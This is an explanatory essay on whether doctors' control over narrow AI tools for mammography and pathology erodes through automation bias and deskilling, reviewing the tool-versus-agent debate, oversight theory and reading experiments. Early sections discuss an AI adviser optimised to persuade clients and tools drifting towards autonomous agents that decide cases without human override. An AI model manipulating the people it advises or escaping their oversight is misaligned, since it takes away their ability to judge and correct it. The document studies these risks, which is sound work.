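# Does human control over narrow AI tools erode through deference and deskilling?

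## The claim that narrow AI tools leave humans in control

Narrow AI tools do one bounded task and give the result to a person to judge. One tool scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, and another outlines suspicious tissue on microscope slides. Hospitals in many countries use such tools, and a doctor usually still makes the final decision. People who worry about more powerful AI often see this arrangement as the safe alternative because the software only advises.

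Deference and deskilling could weaken human control even if no rule changes. A doctor defers by adopting the tool's output in place of their own judgement, which may or may not be wise. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through relying on a tool. Whether these happen, and how badly, is an empirical question. The richest evidence comes from radiology, where doctors interpret scans, and pathology, where they interpret tissue. The best-known study of skill loss is on colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera.

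### The case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early and influential version of the argument. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a research charity that expected advanced AI to be an agent with its own goals. Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. On this account, tools and agents differ only in what they do after calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. An agent executes the action, whereas a tool displays a summary of it, its likely effects and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, and probably in a general AI as well.

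Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, though without any intent to trick the user. The protection against such an error is that the user can look at the output and discard it.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictured advanced AI as a collection of task-focused services and asked whether a very capable adviser would manipulate its clients. If developers optimise advice for results, its score depends on both the chance that the client accepts it and the value of the outcome if the client does, so persuasion raises the score. If developers instead optimise only for the expected outcome given acceptance, the chance of acceptance no longer counts and manipulation gains nothing. Drexler warned that competition between developers may favour seductive advice anyway.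 Drexler also expected people to keep their authority over high-level decisions with little loss: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options."

Drexler wrote that a decision maker short of time could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick gut choice. Drexler counted this as human control, but deference might look the same from outside. Drexler's confidence in human control applied to strategy, where people have time to deliberate. For fast tactical decisions, Drexler expected competition to push control towards machines. A radiologist who reads dozens of screening examinations in one sitting is probably somewhere between the two.

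The most recent book-length defence is *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre (2025) argued that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that society should build "Tool AI" that avoids this combination. In the chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, he wrote that humans should be deeply involved in what a system does and delegate no key decisions to it, and that this is already "the character of most current AI systems." He also conceded that a tool is not inherently safe, comparing it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

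The strongest reason for the view is that a tool's advice has no effect until a person acts on it, so someone has a chance to stop each mistake. When the tool does a single task that the person has spent years learning, that person is about as well placed as anyone to catch the mistake.

Critics have instead mostly questioned whether tools will stay tools. The main reply to Karnofsky is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern. As *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* summarises it, Gwern argues that AIs which only compute in support of humans will be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than more autonomous ones. Drexler has since moved some way towards this view. Reviewing *Reframing Superintelligence* after GPT-4 appeared, Drexler held that the services model still fits the world fairly well but that general agents look easier to build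 than they once did. Hospitals also face pressure towards autonomy, because a tool that needs a doctor for every image saves less of the doctor's time than one that does not.

Even if the tool stays a tool, the argument still depends on the user being able to catch the tool's mistakes, and some of the argument's supporters now say so. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, calls for controllable AI tools and for humans to have both the "authority and capacity" to understand and override them. It separately calls for AI systems to empower their users "rather than enfeeble" them.

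### What control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops a philosophical account of it, starting from the observation that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. A person who is present and able to intervene may still have too little information or too few options, as when the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. The person may also be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do.

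They proposed two necessary conditions. Under *tracking*, the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with temperature but not with humidity. A mammogram tool would fail the condition if its scores moved with the make of the X-ray machine. Under *tracing*, at least one person who designs or works with the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), both conditions are demanding for AI agents in ways that the original formulations did not account for. A narrow tool ought to meet them more easily.

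For someone who checks a tool's output all day, the philosophy requires that they can notice the tool's errors, are free to overrule it, and could do the task without it. The first two abilities closely match conditions that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that an overseer is effective only with enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access") and enough power to change the outcome ("causal power"). They also require self-control, which can weaken when a dull job lets the mind wander, and fitting intentions, meaning roughly that the overseer wants to do the job properly.

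The third ability is more open to dispute. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition, although they doubt that anyone could oversee a system well without it. A passenger who cannot drive can still notice that a self-driving car has run a red light. But in image reading, checking the tool's work is nearly the same as doing the task. To find out at the time whether a tool has missed a cancer, a doctor has to read the image, so a doctor who can no longer read images unaided has lost most of the first ability along with the third.

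Laws that require human oversight can give a doctor the authority to overrule an AI tool, but not the ability to recognize when it may be wrong. Drawing on earlier work on human-machine systems, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility. Their example is a driver who has final authority over a fully autonomous car, but whose authority is close to useless because their attention has drifted and their driving has decayed from lack of practice. They suggest that something similar may happen to a manager who merely signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations.

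Sterz and colleagues point out that people who are free to overrule a tool may still let an output stand if they must file a report after each override and expect to have no good explanation. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. These findings are about how participants felt, and those without a choice may have known just as much as the others.

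How often people override a tool is therefore a poor measure of their control over it. A doctor who agrees with the tool 99 times in 100 may have checked every case and found the tool right, or may have stopped checking.

### How doctors read a mammogram and a slide

Breast screening programmes invite women who have no symptoms. A radiographer takes X-rays of each breast, usually from two angles. The reader, the doctor who interprets a scan or slide, compares the images with any earlier ones and searches for masses, specks of calcium and distortions in the tissue. The reader then either clears the woman until the next round or recalls her for further tests. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge each examination, usually independently, and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements. In the United States, one reader is the norm.

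Further X-rays or an ultrasound reassure most women who come back. If doubt remains, a doctor takes a small tissue sample. Laboratory staff embed it in wax, cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them so the cell nuclei stand out. A pathologist examines the slide at low magnification, looks more closely at anything that seems abnormal, and decides whether it is cancer and, if so, what type it is and how aggressive it looks. To use AI, the laboratory must also scan the slide into a digital image.

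Mistakes in the two jobs have different consequences. An unnecessary recall means some anxious days and a few more tests. Treatment follows directly from the pathologist's report, so an error there can lead to an unneeded operation or leave a cancer untreated.

### Four places for AI

AI can enter this work at four points, with rather different consequences for the person in charge.

While the doctor is reading the image, the software can draw a box around a suspicious spot or score the whole examination. The doctor then sees the output before finishing their own judgement, and perhaps before starting it. Sterz and colleagues warn that outputs can act as an anchor, drawing attention to whatever agrees with them.

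Alternatively, the reader can decide first, and the program can then flag cases that the reader cleared but that it scores as suspicious. This keeps the program's score from swaying the reader's first judgement, although a reader who knows that a check is coming may look less carefully.

A third use is sorting examinations by risk. The program scores each one, and the clinic sends high-scoring ones to two readers and low-scoring ones to one, or moves the urgent ones up the queue. A person still judges every image, but the score determines how much human attention each woman gets. A reader has little reason to question a low score on a case that looks routine.

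In the fourth role, the software decides some cases with no human to overrule it, for instance by clearing the examinations with the lowest scores. In Karnofsky's terms, the program now executes a result instead of displaying it, so it is no longer a tool for those cases. Much of the control passes to whoever sets the threshold, the score above which the program flags a case.

### Counting the mistakes

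A few measures recur in nearly every study. The table below illustrates them with invented but realistically sized numbers for 1,000 women at one round of screening.

| | Recalled | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No cancer | 30 | 962 | 992 |
| Total | 36 | 964 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases the reader flags, here 6 of 8, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases the reader clears, here 962 of 992, or 97%. The *recall rate* is the share of all women called back, here 36 in 1,000, or 3.6%. Only one in six of the women called back has cancer.

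The two women in the top row whom the reader cleared go home with a normal result. If doctors diagnose their cancers before the next screening round, these are called *interval cancers*. Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed cancers, because some tumours develop after the screen and some missed ones stay undetected until the next round. Still, a change that reduces interval cancers has probably helped catch cancers that mattered.

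Sensitivity trades off against specificity, so a study that reports only one of them can make almost any tool look good. For example, a more cautious reader might find a seventh cancer but also recall 20 more healthy women, which would raise sensitivity to 87.5% and the recall rate to 5.7%.

The table also shows why readers can hardly judge their own decline from experience. A reader who goes from finding six cancers in every thousand examinations to finding five misses one more cancer per thousand, and may not learn of it for a year or two.

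### Why medicine is a good test

Medicine, unlike most fields, has a way to check whether a judgement was right. Tissue samples settle most suspicious cases within weeks, and cancer registries record what happens later to women whom a reader cleared. The people in charge are licensed experts with years of training, so a failure is hard to blame on unqualified overseers. Screening programmes are also big enough for trials that can detect a difference of one woman in a thousand. Because these conditions favour human control, erosion found here would be worrying for fields with weaker feedback, while good results would be less likely to apply there.

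The different kinds of study complement one another, and none is enough alone. In a reading experiment, researchers choose the cases and can plant wrong outputs, so they can directly measure how much bad advice sways a reader. However, the readers know that no patient depends on them, and the case sets usually contain far more cancers than they would see in a normal working day. Prospective trials follow real patients and can show whether people do better when doctors use AI, but they measure the doctor and the tool together. If the tool is good enough, the joint result can improve even as the doctor notices less and less, so a successful trial doesn't prove that the doctor is still in control.

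Data from routine screening cover many more women, under ordinary time pressure, but new equipment and staff often arrive with the software, which makes its effect harder to isolate. Monitoring tools already in use can detect drift, a change in a tool's performance after deployment. This matters because readers may go on trusting a program after it has become less reliable. Tests of safeguards compare ways of organising the work, such as hiding the output until the reader has committed to a judgement. To learn whether doctors could still do the job without the tool, researchers have to take it away and see how well they perform.

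## Theory: why people defer to a tool and lose skills

Engineers saw operators defer to automation and lose skills in chemical plants and cockpits decades before software read mammograms. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators usually also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

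### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that they no longer practise. Someone who runs a process by hand every day can move it to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. After years of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, then struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault or the effect of their own correction. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

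Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, who now monitored them, and that later generations would not have that background. The same worry applies to trainee doctors who always have a tool beside them and may never acquire the skill (*never-skilling*).

Monitoring is harder than it looks, because the company installed the automatic system to do the job better than the operator, yet expects the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." A radiologist can check a tool more easily, because the image stays on the screen and the radiologist can judge it independently. That advantage disappears if the tool's score depends on patterns that no human reader can see.

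The last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice on them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) gives a formula for this. In its model, a worker who is less skilled than the AI learns both from its good output and from handling its failures. If π is the chance that the AI works and φ sets the speed of learning, the worker can close at most φπ(1 − π) of the skill gap in one period. Raising the AI's reliability from 95% to 99% cuts that maximum by almost four-fifths. The model assumes that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill, which fits poorly with Bainbridge's account of expert operators who lose theirs.

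### Attention and two kinds of error

Lost skill cannot explain why people who are still competent fail to check a tool's output. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on this and concluded that attention is central. They found that complacency, which roughly means checking a system too little because it usually works, occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

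*Automation bias* is deference that makes a decision worse, and it produces two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the person acts on a wrong output, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software drew a box around a harmless spot. In an *error of omission*, the person misses something because the software did not flag it. Omissions are probably harder to guard against, because a wrong box at least gives the person something to disagree with.

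According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They also found automation bias in teams, which is a problem for double reading if both readers see the same output.

Competition for attention may not fully explain automation bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, and that the difficulty of verifying an output may contribute to it. They describe the evidence on time pressure as mixed, with some studies finding more reliance on automation under pressure and others less.

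Checking is harder still when targets are rare. Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a source where very little happens. Breast screening has few cancers to find, and a good tool leaves even fewer for the reader to find unaided. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool flags 90% of cancers, the reader will see an unflagged cancer about once in 1,250 examinations.

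Reading mammograms differs somewhat from watching a dial, though, because every examination requires a decision. Bainbridge thought that manual operators notice odd behaviour in anything they must look at to control the process. A reader who must judge the image before seeing the tool's output is in a similar position, but one who only confirms outputs is more like someone watching a dial.

### When yielding is the right choice

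Deference is often sensible, and a theory of bias has to allow for that. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer 95% of the time and a reader 85% of the time. Half the cases are diseased, each party is equally good at diseased and healthy cases, and their errors are independent. Over 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader right | 8,075 | 425 | 8,500 |
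| Reader wrong | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The reader and the tool disagree in 1,850 cases, and the tool is right in 1,425 of those, or 77%. If the tool is right 99% of the time, that share rises to about 95%. A reader who knows nothing more about the particular case will therefore get the most answers right by always deferring to the tool. The two together are then exactly as accurate as the tool alone.

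This makes bias harder to measure. Researchers, including Rosbach and colleagues, often count the cases in which wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. The reader who always yields would produce 425 such cases despite following the best available rule. An experiment must also count the 1,425 corrections to show that deference did harm overall.

The reader can improve on the tool's results if the tool's errors cluster in cases the reader can recognise. Suppose the tool is right only 60% of the time on images of breasts with implants, while the reader stays at 85%. The tool would be right in only 21% of their disagreements on such images, so the reader should usually overrule it.

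Information that the tool lacks has a similar effect. For example, the reader may know that a scar came from an earlier operation. If the reader had such knowledge in 185 of the 1,850 disagreements, and was right in nine-tenths of them, overruling the tool in those cases alone would raise the pair's accuracy from 95% to about 96.5%. A reader who could always tell which of them was right would raise it to 99.25%. Human control can therefore improve accuracy by at most a little over four percentage points, and only if the reader knows when to disagree.

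The answer changes again when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, especially when disease is rare. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening, 800 of them have cancer, and the reader and the tool have the same accuracy as before. The tool flags 4,330 women whom the reader would clear, and only 114 of them have cancer. The tool is therefore wrong in about 97% of these cases, although it is right in 77% of all disagreements. Clearing everyone would give the most correct answers, 99.2%, but would find no cancers. Recalling the 4,330 women makes sense only if missing a cancer is more than about 37 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Real screening readers recall far fewer healthy women than this, but how a reader should respond to a disagreement still depends on who flagged the case and how bad each mistake would be.

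When a judgement is a numerical estimate, such as the share of cells on a slide that belong to a tumour, researchers often measure deference by the *weight of advice*. This is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is independent and well meant, and that people on average give only about 0.3. Deferring too little is therefore also a failing. A more precise adviser should get more weight, about 0.8 if its errors are typically half as large as the person's own.

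### From deference to deskilling

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the accumulated effect of delegating tasks that each made sense to delegate. The proposed feedback loop starts when people check a reliable tool less often and so get less practice. They then have weaker grounds for overruling the tool, so they rely on it more.

The loop could sustain itself even if no one is lazy. In the worked example, if the reader's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, the tool is right in 86% of disagreements instead of 77%, which makes deferring to it even more sensible.

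Each link is a separate claim, and it could fail while the others hold.

| Link | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable tool leads to less checking | Readers search less, or catch fewer planted errors, as the tool's reliability rises | Search and error-catching stay the same whatever the reliability |
| Less checking means less practice | Readers stop forming a full judgement of images the tool has cleared | Readers still judge every image fully, or learn as much from studying the output |
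| Less practice weakens the grounds for overruling | Without the tool, readers do worse than before and worse than similar readers who never had it | Unaided accuracy holds up, or falls equally in both groups |
| Weaker grounds lead to more deference | Readers whose unaided skill has fallen go on to accept more wrong outputs from the same tool | Acceptance of wrong outputs does not change as skill falls |

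Comparing heavy and light users at a single point in time cannot show whether the third link holds, because less skilled people may choose to use AI more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) makes a similar point about studies that associate heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking. These studies do not establish that anyone's skill declined.

The first link is not inevitable either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, partly because having it lets them know they could take over.

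Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, worked out what happens if the whole loop operates. Their model follows a person's skill θ and the share of tasks p that the person hands to the AI, both between 0 and 1:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, skill grows through unaided work and decays through delegation, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, the person delegates more whenever their own expected error is larger than the AI's. The AI's skill is θₐ, and the constant κ sets how quickly the person adjusts.

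If p stays fixed, skill settles at one level. For example, with Δ = 2, a person who always delegates a fifth of the work ends up at a skill of about 0.67. If p responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and the starting point determines which one a person reaches. With Δ = 2 and an AI of skill 0.5, someone exactly as good as the AI moves towards full delegation if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. With an AI of skill 0.8, the threshold for someone as good as the AI is a ninth. A better AI therefore makes complete loss of skill more likely, and it also extends the period in which delegation seems to help.

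The extremes of 0 and 1 come from the form of the equations. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a guide to qualitative behaviour and have not fitted it to real people. When they let the person in the model learn from the AI's output, the low-skill outcome improved but did not go away.

The model fits image reading badly in two ways. First, a radiologist who uses a tool still looks at the image, so using the tool is not the same as handing over the task. Second, because feedback on missed cancers is slow, radiologists' reliance probably depends more on how good they believe the tool is than on measured results. In a variant of the model, overestimating the AI makes people more likely to become dependent on it.

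Huang and Vishnoi also say it would count against their theory if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started at the same level, or if a more capable AI did not move the tipping point. To measure skill properly, they recommend testing people without AI on randomly chosen tasks, because people who choose which tasks to do themselves may pick the easy ones.

### Pilots and accountants

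Airline pilots offer some of the best evidence from outside medicine. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator with parts of the automation turned off. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows a pilot how to steer turned off, yet the group's hand flying held up fairly well. During the arrival phase, with both systems off, the pilots strayed from the assigned course in 1 of 48 attempts and from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0 and 1.

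The pilots' thinking skills had declined more. Without the navigation computer, 7 of the 16 pilots misjudged the point at which they had to break off a landing, and 6 failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. The researchers then secretly disabled the failure warnings and introduced faults. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude.

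Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating, and that their skills had declined as a result. That would support the second link of the loop. But mind-wandering can also cause errors during a session without any loss of skill, and nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation.

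Image reading is probably more like navigation and fault-finding than hand flying, because the hard part is deciding what the evidence means. But it also depends on a trained eye, and the pilots' ability to scan their instruments lasted well.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm of nearly 1,000 people that had used a program for seven years to track clients' long-term assets and their depreciation. When the firm dropped the program to simplify its systems, experienced accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it on the job. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, and concluded that reliance on the program had made both individuals and the organisation complacent. People no longer paid attention to what the program did, kept up their own skills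 or checked its output.

This study covers a single firm and relies on what people remembered, with no test of skill before or after. Its most useful finding is that workers and managers can both miss the loss of skill. *AI as Teammate*, by contrast, treats deskilling as the most visible way for AI to harm learning, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. Both can be right, since the loss shows up only if somebody tests people without the tool. Researchers in the best-known colonoscopy study could look for a decline because the doctors did some of their examinations without AI.

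### When the skill is obsolete

The main objection to this is that people lose skills whenever technology improves, and usually nobody minds. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that the loss is no problem when a skill is obsolete, as changing gears by hand is when cars are automatic. Keeping up a useless skill also takes time that people could spend learning something else. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports Rinta-Kahila's view that generative AI differs from earlier technologies because it automates thinking and interpretation. That makes the loss broader, but it doesn't show that a particular skill is still worth having.

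A better test is whether anyone still depends on the skill. The accountants' knowledge looked obsolete for seven years, until their employer changed its software. Hospitals can also lose a tool through a technical failure or a lapsed contract, and staff then have to read the scans without it.

Even while the tool is running, reading skill is not obsolete as long as a hospital relies on it as a safeguard. If a tool became so accurate that doctors did more harm than good by overruling it, the objection would be right about patients' health, but the hospital could no longer claim that the doctor is in control.

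## Radiology experiments: what readers do when the AI is wrong

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge 60 mammography cases without AI. Six weeks later, the readers judged the same cases with a commercial tool from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. The researchers had picked cases on which the tool was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something harmless in 14 of the 20 healthy women.

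On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the tool. Lack of skill can't explain the difference, because the same readers had found most of the cancers six weeks earlier.

Readers did better with the tool on the 14 false alarms, even though it had marked something in every one of these healthy women. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader cleared three of the women unaided and five or six with the tool.

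### Why the readers deferred in only one direction

The eye-tracking explains part of this. When the tool missed a cancer, readers using it made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second, down from 0.47 without it. On false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. Taib and colleagues concluded that readers searched less when the tool had failed to mark the right area.

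But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain losing almost half of the cancers. Readers probably looked straight at some of them and decided they were harmless, partly because the tool hadn't marked them.

An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), presents a similar change in gaze as an improvement. With AI, radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. This is efficient when the tool marks the right place, but a cancer that the tool misses is in the area that radiologists spend less time examining.

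When the tool misses a cancer, there is also no mark for the reader to disagree with. To find the cancer, the reader has to search both breasts as though the tool were not there.

The tool's scores may influence readers as much as its marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it unaided, but only two did so with the tool. Taib and colleagues counted the case as a false alarm, but a reader could easily find a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring. DOTmed reported that low scores also appeared to reassure readers in the 2025 eye-tracking study.

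A Swedish experiment with Lunit software counted only scores of 40 or more as positive. By that standard, the tool's result for this woman was negative, and the readers who cleared her agreed with it. So the readers may have deferred to the tool on the false alarms as well as on the missed cancers.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, ran that Swedish experiment on the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists shared the work of double reading and discussed every case that either reader flagged. They did this first without the tool and then, after six weeks, with it. The table compares their decisions with those of the radiologists who had read the same mammograms for real years before.

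| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Tool alone | 69% | 96% |

The tool shifted the readers towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity. After seeing its output, individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and 6 from clear to suspicious. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168 changed to clear.

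Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In one, the reader adopts the tool's threshold for flagging a case, so one kind of error rises while the other falls. They think programmes could use this deliberately to make readers more consistent. In the other, the reader relies on wrong outputs and makes more errors of both kinds. Taib and colleagues' results fit the first form quite well, because their readers missed more cancers but also recalled fewer healthy women. On this reading, the one-sided deference was largely a general shift towards clearing women. The gaze data are some evidence that the readers also searched less carefully.

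The first two rows of the table show how much an experiment can change readers' behaviour even without AI. On the same images, readers in the experiment found far more cancers than the original readers did, and wrongly recalled a third of the healthy women. The two groups were different people, and the original readers could also see biopsy history and reported symptoms. Still, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to readers in the experiment gradually realising that cancer was common in the set and becoming more cautious.

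Two-thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' study were cancers, which probably also made readers more cautious than usual in the unaided round. Working unaided in a clinic, they might have found fewer than 71% of the cancers the AI missed, so the AI's errors would have lowered detection by less. The study could also understate the drop, because a reader who expects very few cancers may more readily accept an AI output that flags nothing.

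Another weakness is that everyone read without the tool first, and no comparison group read the cases twice unaided. Memory of the first round would probably have helped readers in the second, which would make the true loss larger than the measured one. However, readers might have called back fewer women the second time for reasons unrelated to the tool. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the same fixed order, so their study has the same problem.

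Taib and colleagues' study was also small, with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and it tested one company's tool on readers with little experience of using AI. The drop in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but its size could differ a lot with other tools and cancers. The evidence that sensitivity drops is stronger than the evidence for how much, because researchers also saw a drop with older software. *The message matters* summarises experiments with computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's tools. People missed more cancers when the software's prompts failed to highlight them than when they had no prompts.

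### What the tool must add to break even

A tool can make readers worse at finding the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers overall. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the tool misses 20 of the cancers. An unaided reader with 71% sensitivity on those 20 would find about 14. With the tool, sensitivity on them falls to 39% and the reader finds about 8, a loss of roughly 6. To break even, the tool has to help the reader find about 6 more of the other 80, an increase of about 8 percentage points.

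If the tool misses a share *m* of cancers and the reader's sensitivity on those falls by 32 points, sensitivity on the rest must rise by 32*m*/(1 − *m*) points to offset the loss. The required gain rises quickly as the tool misses more cancers.

| Cancers the tool misses | Cancers lost per 100 | Gain needed on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 6.4 | 8.0 points |
| 30% | 9.6 | 13.7 points |
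| 40% | 12.8 | 21.3 points |

Whether that gain is possible depends on how good the reader already is. A reader who finds 80% of the other cancers unaided has room to gain 8 points, but one who finds 95% can gain at most 5. This may be why AI seems to help generalists most. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a study, published a week after Taib and colleagues' paper, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

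Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' readers found fewer cancers with the tool than without it. With the tool, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23 out of 379. The tool alone missed 31% of the cancers, so by the formula, its marks would have had to raise the readers' detection rate on the rest by about 14 percentage points for them to break even.

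They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Whether that outweighs the extra missed cancers depends on how common cancer is. In the experiment, readers missed one more cancer for every three unnecessary recalls they avoided. If sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts among 1,000 women, 8 of whom had cancer, readers would miss about half a cancer more and avoid about 186 unnecessary recalls, or roughly one more missed cancer for every 380 recalls avoided. Neither ratio describes a real screening programme, since none recalls a third of its healthy women, but a test set in which half the cases are cancers can't show whether the trade is worthwhile.

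AI support can also help readers more than it harms them. For example, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that sensitivity was higher with AI support in the Swedish screening trial MASAI.

### Errors that researchers planted

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong grades that the researchers had chosen.

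| Readers | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment did not test readers without suggestions, so these figures don't isolate the harm done by wrong advice, although people often cite them that way. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones subtracted 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, right suggestions added 40 points and wrong ones subtracted 20. Each reader also saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms,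 so part of the gap could exist because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder.

The results are better evidence of how well readers told good advice from bad. Inexperienced readers agreed with about 80% of the right suggestions and may have agreed with nearly as many of the wrong ones, since they gave the correct grade in only 20% of those cases. Their agreement with wrong suggestions could be lower, because a reader can reject a suggestion and still choose another wrong grade. The very experienced readers agreed with 82% of the right suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones.

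A reader who accepted every AI suggestion would have graded 28 of the 40 test mammograms correctly, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would score about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced group did better than accepting everything, and only slightly. The other two groups lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice.

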